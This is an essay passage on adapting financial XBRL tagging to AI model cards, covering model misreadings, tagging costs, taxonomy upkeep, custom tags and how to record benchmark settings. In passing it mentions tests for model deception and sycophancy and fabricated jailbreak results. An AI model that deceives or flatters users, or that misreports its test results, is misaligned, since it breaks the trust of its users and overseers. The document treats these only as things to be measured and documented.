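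*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) illustrates how models misread documents, though it didn't compare formats. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. They saw three pages at a time and had to name the page and quote the passage that contained the number. The best model answered 84.5% of the answerable questions correctly, after a second try at answers that failed an automatic check.

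In the basic test, 944 wrong answers came with a genuine quotation and passed every check. In 57% of them, the model gave the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, and in 30% it took a number from the right line but the wrong period or column. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025, the model found the right line of four numbers but chose minus 2,874 instead of 3,145.

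The same thing could easily happen with a system card. Developers often print one table with a row for each test and a column for each model, including the previous version and a few competitors. A careless reader can find the right row but take the score from the wrong column, and so credit a developer with a competitor's result.

Four of the five ranked models that could reason at length before answering made significantly fewer errors of this kind when they did, which suggests that better models will make fewer too. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so a regulator that can afford those models would probably see lower error rates. Farr and colleagues' ranking of the formats has held up reasonably well, but the size of the gap between them is too unreliable to plan around.

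The correct answers in Nandula's study came from the companies' own tags. Without them, somebody would have had to read the filings and write down 1,000 answers by hand, and we would know much less about how well the models did. Tags remain just as useful for checking models' answers as AI improves.

### One question, five answers

Tags can also make a question harder to answer. Björn Fastabend, who runs the unit that collects XBRL data at Germany's financial regulator, describes an example in *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026). He loaded three years of tagged data from 100 large US companies into a database, connected a language model to it, and asked five times in a row whether any companies had increased their revenue in 2024 while their net income fell. He got five different answers.

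The values were all in the database, although he had suspected the model of making them up. The SEC's taxonomy had 80 tags related to revenue, and the question didn't specify one, so the model picked a different tag each time.

This would have happened even if every figure in the database had been tagged perfectly. The tags showed what each company had reported, but not what Fastabend meant by "revenue". A person reading the reports might have had the same problem, but would probably have used one definition throughout.

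Fastabend added software that picks the most suitable tag for a question before the search begins. After that, the same question gave the same answer every time, but this would also happen if the software always picked the wrong kind of revenue. Fastabend says he doesn't know whether the answer was correct, because he is not a finance specialist.

If an AI taxonomy has a dozen tags for variants of one test, a journalist who asks which model scored highest may get several answers, each based on real scores from a different variant. The scheme's operator would need to publish a default tag for each common question or have the software prompt the journalist to choose a variant.

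### Letting AI apply the tags

If models can read filings, they could also propose a tag for each figure, and preparers could correct the mistakes.

Choosing the exact tag proved difficult for models because the US accounting taxonomy has more than 10,000 entries, many of them similar. Du and Tang cite a benchmark, FinTagging, on which models were much better at identifying figures than at matching them to the exact tag. XBRL International's *Is AI ready to revolutionise financial analysis?* (2025) summarised new research as showing that models could not accurately identify financial meaning most of the time.

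But that was in June 2025, and today's best models presumably do much better. Researchers are also finding ways to make it easier to choose the right tag. *XBRLTagRec* (2026) uses a model trained on financial material, then has a language model re-rank the candidate tags. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* addresses the problem that models learn to tag from existing filings, which contain wrong tags.

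An AI taxonomy with 200 tags would be far easier for a model to apply than one with 10,000. At first the model would have no past filings to learn from, but it could read all of the definitions before choosing a tag.

Tags can still be useful when AI can read prose, because it matters who runs the AI. When a developer uses it to tag its own model card, someone who knows what the score means can fix a mistake once, before publication. If readers use AI to extract the score instead, each of them repeats the work, they may get different results, and none of them knows for certain what the developer meant. The case for tagging does get weaker, since a model that can tag a document reliably can also read it reliably, which makes tags less necessary just as they become easier to produce.

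A tag also makes the developer responsible for a specific value. If a model reading the disclosure misinterprets an ambiguous sentence, the developer can blame that model, but it can't do so for a value it tagged and published itself. For a regulator, this accountability may be worth more than any gain in reading accuracy.

### What tagging costs

The surveys of tagging costs are old and don't agree very well. The SEC staff's report cites an accountants' survey of 1,032 smaller companies in 2018, which found a median cost of $2,500 a year for those that paid someone else to do all the tagging. Another survey that year, of 139 companies listed on Nasdaq and others, found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report, or $22,500 a year for the three quarterly reports alone. Larger companies have more to tag, which probably explains much of the difference. Both surveys came before Inline XBRL.

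The report cites a more recent SEC estimate, from 2023, that smaller filers typically paid outside firms or software vendors $1,500 to $5,000 a year and larger ones paid $5,000 to $30,000.

The SEC estimates that companies also spend 53 hours of their own staff's time per filing. XBRL US surveyed 26 companies in 2025 and estimated about 22 hours. Over four filings a year, the totals are 212 and 88 hours. The SEC staff kept their own figure, partly because the 26 companies might not be typical. This seems fair, particularly as XBRL US would like the number to be low. But the staff's figure also began as an estimate, and a proper survey would be more useful than either.

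Costs do tend to fall. For small companies they dropped by 45% between 2014 and 2017, as filers and their suppliers gained experience.

A typical model card has fewer numbers than a set of accounts, so tagging one should be fairly cheap. The shared costs of maintaining the taxonomy and the filing system are more of a concern. In finance, thousands of companies benefit from both. A scheme that covered only the leading AI developers might have a few dozen members, and its taxonomy would cost nearly as much to maintain as one for finance.

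### Should small filers be exempt?

In 2026 the SEC asked whether it should exempt the smallest filers from tagging. In a letter about the SEC's wider plans to reform its disclosure rules, XBRL US (2026) accepted that reducing the reporting burden is important, but pointed out that the SEC had supported XBRL for 17 years and encouraged the agency to continue doing so.

There is a case for exempting small companies. Farr and colleagues found that AI makes fewer mistakes with small, simple companies, so investors in those companies would lose the least if the tags disappeared. But the saving would be modest if the typical small company really does spend about $2,500 a year on outside help. Exempt companies would also drop out of any comparison that relies on tags, unless users went back to extracting their figures from prose.

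Company size is a poor way to decide which AI developers must tag their disclosures, because a small developer can release a very capable model. It would make more sense to ask small developers for fewer tags but keep the ones that matter for safety.

The SEC took up the broader question on 9 November 2026, at a roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, as *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) explains. The programme covered how market participants use AI and structured data together, the costs and risks of doing so, and how the SEC could help. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called AI an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient, but warned that it depends entirely on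 the integrity of its inputs.

Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but it doesn't settle whether the inputs need tags. The SEC's actions are a little more informative. By June 2026 it had voted to establish data standards it had proposed jointly with eight other agencies, with common identifiers for things like companies, places and dates. So it doesn't seem to think AI has made structured data obsolete.

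### Which parts of an AI document to tag

A designer can tag some items and leave the rest as prose. A decent test is whether two careful people, each given the document, would write down the same value for an item. If they would, a tag can hold that value, but if they would disagree, a tag would mostly hide the disagreement.

The item should also be worth the effort of tagging, either because people want to compare it across many documents or because a model could easily misread it. Test scores meet both conditions.

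| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Tag, with the unit and the test's version and settings | Models mix up units and columns |
| Model name and version, release date | Tag | Software needs them to match a score to the right model |
| A count, such as the number of serious incidents | Tag, with the period | A count without a period means little |
| Whether outsiders tested the model before release | Tag as yes, no or withheld | It has a definite answer that people will want to compare |
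| Whether the developer promises to report serious incidents | Tag as yes or no, with a link to the wording | Readers need to see the conditions |
| Why the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough | Prose | The reasoning is the whole point |
| Likely misuses and known weaknesses | Prose | New ones won't fit an old list |

Yes-or-no items need careful wording. "Did anyone outside the company test the model before release?" is a factual question, but every developer will answer yes to "Did the company test the model adequately?" For an item about a promise, "yes" can cover anything from a firm commitment to a sentence full of exceptions, so the link to the promise's wording is important.

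A developer can leave the explanation of its safeguards as prose and still put one label around the whole passage, just as companies tagged each footnote as a single block in their first year of XBRL. Software can then find the passage, and a person or a language model can read it. If Du and Tang are right that finding the evidence is most of the difficulty, these labels would help a lot for little effort. A new scheme could begin with them and perhaps 20 tagged items, and add more only once people start using those.

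## Building a shared vocabulary, with test results in model cards as the example

Even a list of 20 tags needs definitions, and somebody has to revise them as AI changes. US accounting has an established process for this, but AI has only several competing proposals, so two developers can easily use different names for the same thing or the same name for different things.

### How a tag is added, changed and retired

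A new accounting tag usually begins with a new accounting rule. When the FASB changes what companies must disclose, its staff draft tags for the new items and ask the public to comment. They used to do this once a year for the whole taxonomy, allowing 60 days. Since 2018, according to FASB (2021), they have asked for comments on the tags when they issue the rule. This seems better, because people who are already arguing about what a new disclosure means will notice if the tag defines it differently.

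Companies can also request tags during a comment period, and the FASB has acted on recommendations from insurance and financial services groups, as Compliance Week reported.

Besides describing a tag in words, the taxonomy specifies its data type, whether its value belongs to a single date or a whole period, and the debit or credit assumption behind many of the early sign errors. A tag for a test score would need similar details, such as whether a higher number is better, because an error rate of 5% and an accuracy of 95% can describe the same performance.

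The FASB staff collect each year's changes in one release. The 2026 release came out on 15 December 2025 and covered accounting standards published before 1 December, according to FASB (2025). One set of amendments just missed that deadline. XBRL International's *FASB updates development taxonomy for codification improvements* (2026) explains that the staff put the tags for these amendments in a "Development Taxonomy", a public list of tags that aren't official yet. Companies that adopt the amendments early can base custom tags on that list until the 2027 release. If the SEC accepts the 2027 release in March, as it did the 2026 release, those companies will have waited about 15 months for official tags.

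Much of the yearly work is rewording. The changes proposed for 2024 included clearer labels and better references to the accounting rules, according to the SEC's *FASB Technical and Other Improvements for 2024 U.S. GAAP Taxonomy* (2023). Deloitte's *FASB Staff Releases Proposed SEC Taxonomy Improvements* (2026) describes similar edits to a companion taxonomy for 2027.

The FASB also retires tags. In 2015 it dropped 290 because hardly anyone used them, they duplicated other tags, or they served a transition period that had ended. A retired tag keeps a label showing what to use instead. XBRL US's *Deprecated element is used in the filing* (2016) sets out an automatic check, in force since January 2017, that flags any filing containing a retired tag and refers the company to that label.

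Most of this routine would suit AI, but the timetable would be too slow. When Phan and colleagues published the test *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. By November 2026 a model had scored 74.2%, and the test's makers had already issued a refined version. On the FASB's schedule, a test published in January 2025 would have received its official tag in about March 2026, well over halfway through those 22 months. An AI taxonomy should probably add tags every month or two and leave merging and retiring them to an annual review.

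### Too few tags, or too many

If a taxonomy has too few tags, filers invent their own. Suppose an AI taxonomy has no tag for tests of whether a model deceives its users. One developer creates "DeceptionRate", another creates "HonestyScore", and software can't match them. Custom tags also attract more errors, partly because the preparer has to enter the data type and other details by hand, according to Journal of Accountancy.

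When a taxonomy has too many similar tags, filers pick the wrong one. The early US taxonomy had about 17,000 tags, including more than 50 for interest income. The article advised filers to choose the narrowest definition that fits, even if the tag sits in another industry's part of the taxonomy. It also warned that a misspelled search term can hide the right tag. Searching this carefully is difficult when a filing is due within days.

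Preparers also create custom tags when a taxonomy is so big that they fail to find the right standard tag, so adding more standard tags could make the problem worse. Some early filers created duplicate tags for an item that appeared in several places. Preferred dividends, for instance, can appear in three financial statements, but all three should use the same tag.

The FASB began simplifying its taxonomy in 2014. Nitchman (2014), in *2015 US GAAP Taxonomy Released*, expected that removing unused tags would help filers find the right ones. The FASB then addressed cases where the taxonomy offered several ways to tag the same fact. It acknowledged that some of the changes could affect many filers, but said the people it consulted wanted the inconsistencies removed. More recently, it has added information about how tags relate to each other, partly to help preparers choose the right tag. The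 SEC's *Proposed Improvements for the 2025 GAAP Financial Reporting Taxonomy Reference Project* (2024) describes a similar effort to improve the references attached to each tag.

Test results could produce an enormous taxonomy very quickly. Suppose there are 50 tests, each run with or without tools, under one of three rules about repeated attempts, and with either a person or a model marking the answers. A separate tag for every combination would require

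50 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 600 tags.

If the taxonomy has one tag per test and records the settings in separate fields, it needs only 50 tags and seven possible settings. XBRL can do this with dimensions. In the 2015 taxonomy, for example, the FASB added dimensions that let insurers break down guaranteed benefits by type of guarantee and type of benefit.

Dimensions can also create duplicates. If the taxonomy has a tag called "Score with tools" and also a field for tools, one developer will use the tag and another the field. The FASB had to remove redundant dimensions for this reason.

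### Why identifiers come first

Suppose one file has a score for "Claude Fable 5.2" and another has one for "Fable 5.2, November release". A person would guess these are the same model, but software treats them as two unless both files contain the same identifier, a code that refers to exactly one model. Even perfect tags don't solve this problem, because they identify the measurement, not the model.

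The SEC and eight other agencies drew up joint standards under the Financial Data Transparency Act that deal with the same problem in finance. The SEC adopted them on 8 June 2026, according to XBRL International's *US regulators establish joint data standards under the FDTA* (2026). They contain seven identifiers for companies, swaps, classes of other financial instruments, dates, US states, countries and currencies.

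To identify companies, the agencies chose the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code already used worldwide. Some commenters objected that it wasn't really free. The agencies answered in the Federal Register (2026) that anyone can download and reuse the codes at no cost, although a company pays roughly $50 to $100 to register and the same each year to renew. Others pointed out that some people and small businesses can't get an LEI. The agencies replied that a form can accept a different identifier, and that a code still identifies its owner after the owner stops paying to renew it.

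They had less success with financial products. They proposed a common identifier for individual financial instruments but dropped it after many commenters opposed it. So there will be a standard way to identify the company that issued a bond, but not the bond itself.

The argument about dates is an example of what a standard can leave flexible. The agencies first proposed writing 1 October 2026 as 20261001, without separators. Firms that trade derivatives already write 2026-10-01 and didn't want to rebuild their systems. The agencies decided that only the order of year, month and day mattered, because software can easily add or remove hyphens. An AI scheme could similarly accept either 74.2% or 0.742, as long as developers state the unit. But it would have to require them to state which version of a test they ran, because software can't work that out from the score.

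The agencies also considered a shared taxonomy and decided against one. Commenters disagreed about the idea, and some worried that it wouldn't suit local governments, which use several kinds of accounting. The agencies required only that data formats have certain properties, such as being searchable, openly licensed and clear about what each item means. Under their reading of the law, a PDF or web page whose data follows no defined structure doesn't count as machine-readable, which would rule out nearly all of today's system cards.

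It is too early to know how well the standards work. The SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) states that the rule, which took effect on 1 October, does not change any reporting requirements by itself. Seven of the agencies must first write their own rules, which must take effect within two years of the joint rule.

An AI scheme could identify developers right away. Companies can use the LEI, and a hobbyist who can't get one could use their account name on the site that hosts the model. Models are more like bonds, since they have no common identifier, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Each version needs its own code, and developers should issue a new one whenever they change the model's behaviour. Tests need version codes for the same reason.

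### What model cards call the same thing

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documentation for five leading models, from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, or about nine per document. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

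They grouped the names with fuzzy matching, which pairs similar pieces of text, so the 97 is approximate. It may also include names that should stay separate. On Hugging Face, "Usage" often introduces sample code, while "Intended use" describes what the developer thinks the model is for. Someone building a taxonomy would have to read the sections before merging them, though a licence section doesn't need eight different names.

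More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards included something on the model's architecture, its evaluation and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias, but often only in general terms.

In the best-known earlier study, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads, which is a reasonable argument for documentation.

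The two studies are weak evidence that evaluation has gone from neglected to nearly universal. A sample of 100 cards may contain far more well-known models than a sample of 32,111, and the studies used different methods to judge the sections. In both studies, developers document the technical side of a model better than its limits.

### Why a complete card can still be wrong

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models. They divided 100 points among eight sections, with 25 for safety evaluation and 20 for critical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only 5 for hardware, software and energy use. (The text mentions 23 subsections and the table lists 36, which is a little unfortunate in a paper about inconsistent documentation.)

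For each subsection, their software searched the web for relevant public documents and gave the results to three language models. Each model labelled the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decided. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

Voting helps if the models make independent mistakes. If each of the three mislabels one item in ten, two or more will be wrong on the same item only 2.8% of the time. But all three read the same search results. If the search misses a developer's page on child safety, all three will probably label the information "absent", and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

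The largest deficit was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (made-up statements) and 58% of those for child safety. Some of these losses may be unfair, because the sample included vision models. A model that only labels photographs can hardly be sycophantic, so its developer shouldn't lose points for not testing it for sycophancy. A taxonomy needs a "not applicable" value for such cases.

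None of these points depend on whether the information is true. If a developer accidentally printed 47.2% instead of 74.2%, its score would stay the same. A developer that invented two pages of detailed jailbreak results would score higher than one that honestly wrote "We did not test this". The score also does not reflect tests that a developer ran but left out. Completeness scores make it easy to find missing sections, and a shared vocabulary would make it even easier, but if a regulator rewarded high scores, developers would mostly respond by writing longer model cards.

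### The schemes that already exist

Several groups have proposed ways to standardise AI documentation. Hugging Face's metadata is the most widely used because it is part of the site where developers publish their models. *AI Cards*, by Golpayegani, Hupont, Panigutti and colleagues (2024), is a research proposal inspired by the EU's AI Act, with one version for people and another for software. McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones.

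Every Eval Ever, a newer project by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI testing researchers, combines a common file format for test results with a public collection of them. The European Commission published its Model Documentation Form in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting a standard for describing AI systems and data. In early 2026, the standard was still moving from a "zero draft", a very early version, to a final one, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026).

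| Scheme | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | Field names for the licence, languages and datasets, and for a score's task, dataset and metric | Risks and limits, and most of the settings behind a score |
| AI Cards | Terms for a system's purpose, risks and safeguards | The details of individual test results |
| STREAM | What a report should explain about a test, including how the result affected decisions | Codes that software can read, and tests in other fields |
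| Every Eval Ever | A format for a result, its source, its metric and its settings | What to do when the developer never published the settings |
| EU Model Documentation Form | A list of facts about the model and its training, and which authorities or customers receive each one | Comparison by the public, and most test results |
| NIST's draft | Shared fields and definitions, with room for each industry to adapt them | The final wording |

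NIST would handle different industries through what it calls profiles. Every card would use the same core fields, and a profile for healthcare or finance would specify how they apply there. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, held a session on the draft with businesses and afterwards favoured profiles. I can see the appeal, but a profile should only add fields or narrow the definitions of core ones. If the healthcare profile counts near misses as incidents and the finance profile doesn't, the same field will mean different things in the two industries.

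The EU form has the most careful definitions. It calls for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to at least two significant figures, so two people filling in the form for the same model should write down the same number.

A designer probably shouldn't start a seventh scheme. Mamirov and colleagues rejected a completely new framework because developers already face too many. They recommended supplementing existing model cards with a machine-readable file of 20 to 30 core fields. For test results, Every Eval Ever is the obvious place to start, with questions from STREAM added for dangerous capabilities. But neither can supply information that developers don't publish. Reuel and colleagues found that the published record nearly always lacked at least one setting needed to repeat a test.

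### Turning one score into a fact

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. To turn this score into a fact that software can safely compare with others, a preparer would fill in something like the following:

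| Field | What the headline score provides | What the preparer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5.2 | A code for the exact version and its reasoning setting |
| Test version | Humanity's Last Exam | The edition of the questions, and whether the model answered all of them |
| Value and unit | 74.2, per cent | The definition: correct answers divided by questions asked |
| Tools | Yes | Which tools, and any websites the model couldn't visit |
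| Attempts | Nothing | The number per question, and how they were combined |
| Scorer | Nothing | The person or model that marked the answers |
| Tester and date | Anthropic, by November 2026 | The date of the run |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | A margin of error, and how the preparer calculated it |

The tools field needs more detail than "yes" because the exam's questions are public. A model that can search the web, unlike one that has only a calculator, might find a page that discusses the answer, so developers may block some websites during the test.

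Attempts can matter even more. Imagine a model that has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. With one attempt at each question, it scores about 60%. If it gets three independent attempts and the tester counts a question as correct when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%.

Real models gain less than this because they get some questions wrong every time. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell how much of a score comes from extra attempts.

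The scorer matters because many of the exam's answers are short pieces of text, and testers commonly use another language model to decide whether they match the official ones. Suppose the marker accepts 5% of wrong answers. A model that truly deserves 72.8% would then receive

72.8 + 0.05 × 27.2 ≈ 74.2%.

For the margin of error, suppose that Fable answered all 2,500 questions once. It then got 1,855 of them right. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all the similar questions that someone could have asked, the standard error is

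√(0.742 × 0.258 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that on either side, from 72.5% to 75.9%. This covers only the luck of which questions are in the exam. It doesn't cover a lenient marker or answers found online, so the field has to record what kind of uncertainty the number represents.

A preparer could fill in most of this table in a few minutes, because the software that ran the test already has the settings. Someone trying to reconstruct those settings a year later might not be able to.

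### Why the refined exam needs its own tag

In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam from the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. A hurried preparer could put both scores under an "HLE" tag, and software would then report that Fable beats Opus by 6.2 points.

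Fable may well be the better model, but we can't tell by how much from this subtraction, because the two results involve different models, questions and testers, and possibly different tools.

Changing the questions can by itself move a score by more than the 6.2 points between the two scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the original exam's 2,500 questions have a wrong official answer, and that a model answers 80% of all questions correctly. On the original exam, the tester marks it wrong on all 250 faulty questions and right on 80% of the other 2,250, so it gets 1,800 out of 2,500, or 72%. With the faulty questions removed, the same model scores 80%, which is 8 points higher. Opus took the refined version, so an effect like this would hide part of Fable's lead.

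Refinement could also lower scores. If the makers removed questions that had proved easy, the same model would do worse on the new version, and Fable's real lead would be less than 6.2 points. So software couldn't convert one score into the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

The settings can stay in separate fields under either tag, because software can filter on them. For example, a user can request only HLE-Diamond scores obtained with tools and one attempt. Each set of questions should have its own tag, because scores on different questions aren't comparable. The exam's makers are best placed to register each new version and say what they changed, much as the FASB both writes accounting rules and maintains the tags for them.

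This also affects how to retire a tag. When the FASB replaces a duplicate tag, a company can usually report the same number under the new one. If an AI taxonomy retires the tag for the original exam and points developers to HLE-Diamond, they have to run the new test, and the old scores must stay under the old tag. But if every HLE-Diamond question comes unchanged from the original exam, a developer that kept its model's answers to individual questions can calculate the new score from its answers to those 1,000 questions, without running the test. Every Eval Ever has room for such question-by-question results, which is a good reason to ask developers for them.

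## Custom tags: allowing for what is new without letting firms hide

Filers will always have things to report that the taxonomy doesn't cover yet, however often it is updated, and every custom tag they create to fill the gap makes their filings harder to compare.

Ethan Rouen, then a doctoral student in accounting at Columbia Business School, wrote in Fortune in 2014 that Exxon Mobil and Chevron both had a line called "Total revenue and other income" in their income statements. Chevron used a standard tag for it, but Exxon used a custom one. An investor who added up the oil industry's revenue by searching for the standard tag would have left out Exxon.

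A ban on custom tags would prevent this, but a company with a new kind of income would then have to leave it untagged or report it under a tag that means something else. Using the wrong tag is arguably worse than inventing one, because software would compare the number with numbers that measure something different. The SEC allows a filer to invent a tag only if no standard one fits. Exxon's custom tag looks unnecessary under that rule, at least if Chevron's tag was right. Exxon didn't respond to Rouen's request for comment.

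### How many tags companies invent

The custom tag rate is the share of a filing's line-item tags that the filer created. SEC staff average it across annual reports. For companies that use US accounting rules, the average fell from 18% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, according to XBRL US (2025), and the larger companies were at 16%. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) shows that the rate also fell for most size groups between 2022 and 2023.

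Long-run progress has been slow. The average was 20% in 2014, and the three-point drop since then is approximate because the staff have changed which text tags they count. The rate also jumped in 2020, to between 19% and 21% depending on company size, perhaps because companies had unusual things to report during the pandemic.

Foreign companies that report to the SEC under international accounting standards (IFRS) create far more custom tags. The SEC's *IFRS* (2024) reports that their custom-tag rate in 2022 was 42% for the statements and notes together and 21% for the main statements alone. Both rates changed little in 2023.

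The 42% and the American 18% are not directly comparable, because the staff leave out tags for basic company information, which are nearly always standard, from the international count but apparently not from the US one. They made a fairer comparison for 2017, using only the main statements, and got 16% for IFRS filers and 9% for US ones. The more likely reason for this gap is that IFRS gives companies more freedom in how they lay out their accounts. Inexperience doesn't explain much of it. Although 2017 was the IFRS filers' first compulsory year, US companies were at 11% in 2011, the first year in which all of them had to file, and the IFRS rate for the main statements rose almost every year after 2017 until 2021.

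The custom tag rate also counts every tag equally, so Exxon could have had one of the lowest rates in the country and still been missing from the search that investors run most often.

*Flex or Break?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2011) examined custom tags in filings from April 2009 to June 2010, when only the largest companies had to tag their filings. It found that 40% of the custom tags duplicated a standard one, and another 21% combined standard tags or split them up. New concepts made up 30%, though many were only variants of existing ones.

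If 40% of custom tags were still duplicates, about 7% of all the tags in an average US annual report would be needless (0.17 × 0.40 = 0.068). The true figure is probably lower now, because the 40% comes from companies' first attempts, but duplicates still occur. In September 2024 the SEC (2024) reminded filers that a standard tag exists for expected losses on money they have promised to lend but haven't yet lent. Some filers had been creating their own, perhaps partly because the standard tag's name is 59 characters long.

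Filing software explains some of the worst cases. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) examined companies that had invented more than half of their tags. Of these, 96% were smaller companies, even though smaller companies should have simpler accounts, and 64% of those used the same three filing providers. The staff didn't say what share of all small companies those three served, so we can't be sure the providers were at fault. Still, 64% looks high for three of the about 34 providers in the market by then.

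The larger companies in the sample mostly had good reasons for their custom tags. They often copied the definition of a similar standard tag and changed the wording to show what was different, so they had evidently looked for a standard tag first.

### Do companies hide bad results this way?

Rouen thought that some firms might use custom tags to hide information. In research with 28msec, a company that extracts data from XBRL filings, he found that companies used more custom tags as they gained experience, although the SEC had expected them to use fewer. Companies that used custom tags were more likely to have had a poor period and had a larger gap between reported income and cash flow, which can be a sign of manipulation. Analysts' forecasts were also less accurate for companies with more custom tags.

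This pattern would worry a regulator, but a bad year can produce it even when a company isn't hiding anything. A company that closes factories and sells a division may need new tags to report these unusual items. If it also writes down the value of its equipment, its income falls while its cash doesn't change, so the gap between the two can widen as well.

The finding about experience also has an innocent explanation. Companies began tagging footnotes in detail in their second year of tagging, and footnotes need more custom tags. The SEC staff, who tracked only the main statements, saw the largest companies' custom tag rate fall steadily over the same years.

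Using a custom tag is also a rather weak way to hide a number, because the number is still printed in the report. It could fool only people who rely entirely on software. I doubt Exxon was trying to hide its revenue.

Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash interpret similar correlations as signs of complicated accounting. They studied 3,678 companies' reports for fiscal 2012, according to FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity with XBRL*. The average company used 338 different tags, including 69 it had created itself. Companies with more custom tags were more likely to correct their accounts later and to report serious weaknesses in their internal controls (the procedures meant to keep the accounts right), and they paid their auditors more. But utilities averaged 112 custom tags while wholesalers and retailers averaged 48, and that difference probably doesn't mean utilities have over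 twice as much to hide.

*The Financial Reporting Supply Chain and Use of XBRL Extensions* also links custom tags to control weaknesses and late earnings announcements. However, it finds that companies with more custom tags have more analysts following them, which would be surprising if companies used the tags to avoid attention.

### What share prices and analysts can tell us

Lim, Richardson and Smith (2023), in *Does XBRL Tagging Indicate Disclosure Quality?*, measured synchronicity, which is how closely a company's share price moves with other share prices. Researchers usually calculate it from R², the fraction of the variation in a share's returns that market and industry movements account for. After annual reports came out, synchronicity was higher for companies that used more standard tags and lower for those that used more custom ones. They concluded that custom tags reduce the quality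 of disclosure.

A share price may have low synchronicity, meaning it moves less closely with the market, because investors can't compare the company with others or because they have learned something that applies only to that company. Justified custom tags are supposed to provide such information. The study therefore gives some evidence that the two kinds of tag are associated with different price behaviour, but it can't show that the custom tags did any harm.

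Analysts' forecasts are easier to interpret because a smaller error is better. *Extended XBRL tags and financial analysts' forecast error and dispersion* (Johnston, 2020) found that companies with more custom tags had smaller forecast errors and less disagreement among analysts. Custom tags in the footnotes accounted for this, while those in the main statements were associated with slightly larger errors.

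This is close to the opposite of what Rouen found, and complexity could be the reason. *The Effect of Accounting Reporting Complexity on Financial Analysts* shows that forecasts are worse for companies with complicated accounts, and those companies also need more custom tags. Here is an invented example with 200 companies, showing how far analysts' forecasts of earnings per share miss on average:

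| | Few custom tags | Many custom tags |
|---|---|---|
| Simple companies | 80 companies, miss by 5 cents | 20 companies, miss by 4 cents |
| Complicated companies | 20 companies, miss by 11 cents | 80 companies, miss by 10 cents |
| All companies | 6.2 cents | 8.8 cents |

Custom tags are associated with better forecasts in both groups. They look harmful in the bottom row because most of the companies that use many of them are complicated.

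Johnston addressed this with instrumental variables. The researcher finds something that affects how many custom tags a company uses but has no other connection with forecast errors, and looks only at the differences in tag use that it causes. Filing software might work, if some programs produce more custom tags than others and companies choose their software for unrelated reasons. If the instrument is sound, this method can show that custom tags improve forecasts, which an ordinary correlation can't. But nobody can fully prove that an instrument has no other connection with the result, since careless companies might, for example, choose cheaper software.

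Other research on analysts is mixed. Felo, Kim and Lim (2018), in *Can XBRL Detailed Tagging of Footnotes Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment?*, found that forecasts were less likely to improve after detailed footnote tagging began if a company's footnote tags were custom. This is in tension with Johnston's result, which also came from the footnotes. In *Extended XBRL taxonomies and Financial Analysts' Information*, a conference paper, custom tags look bad overall, but those in the balance sheet and income statement look good once the analysis controls for the overall rate of custom tags. *The Association between Extensions in XBRL Disclosures and Financial Information Environment* finds that custom tags were associated with poorly informed investors in the early years and better informed ones later, which would make sense if the early tags included many pointless duplicates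 and the later ones conveyed more information.

*Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* uses the SEC's three-step timetable to compare companies that had started tagging with companies that hadn't yet. After companies started tagging, they made smaller discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to move profit between periods. The reduction was associated with standard tags but not with custom tags. The first result is fairly convincing because the SEC set the starting dates, but that helps less with the second, because each company still chose its own mix of tags. Even if the second result is right, it shows only that custom tags failed to discourage manipulation, not that companies use them to manipulate.

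So I think few custom tags are attempts to hide something, and most result from complicated accounts, poor software or carelessness. None of these studies measures intent, though. A better test would be to look for companies that kept the same printed label on a line but switched from a standard tag to a custom one in a bad quarter. Complicated accounts wouldn't explain that switch if the line still covered the same things.

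### What happened when the SEC asked

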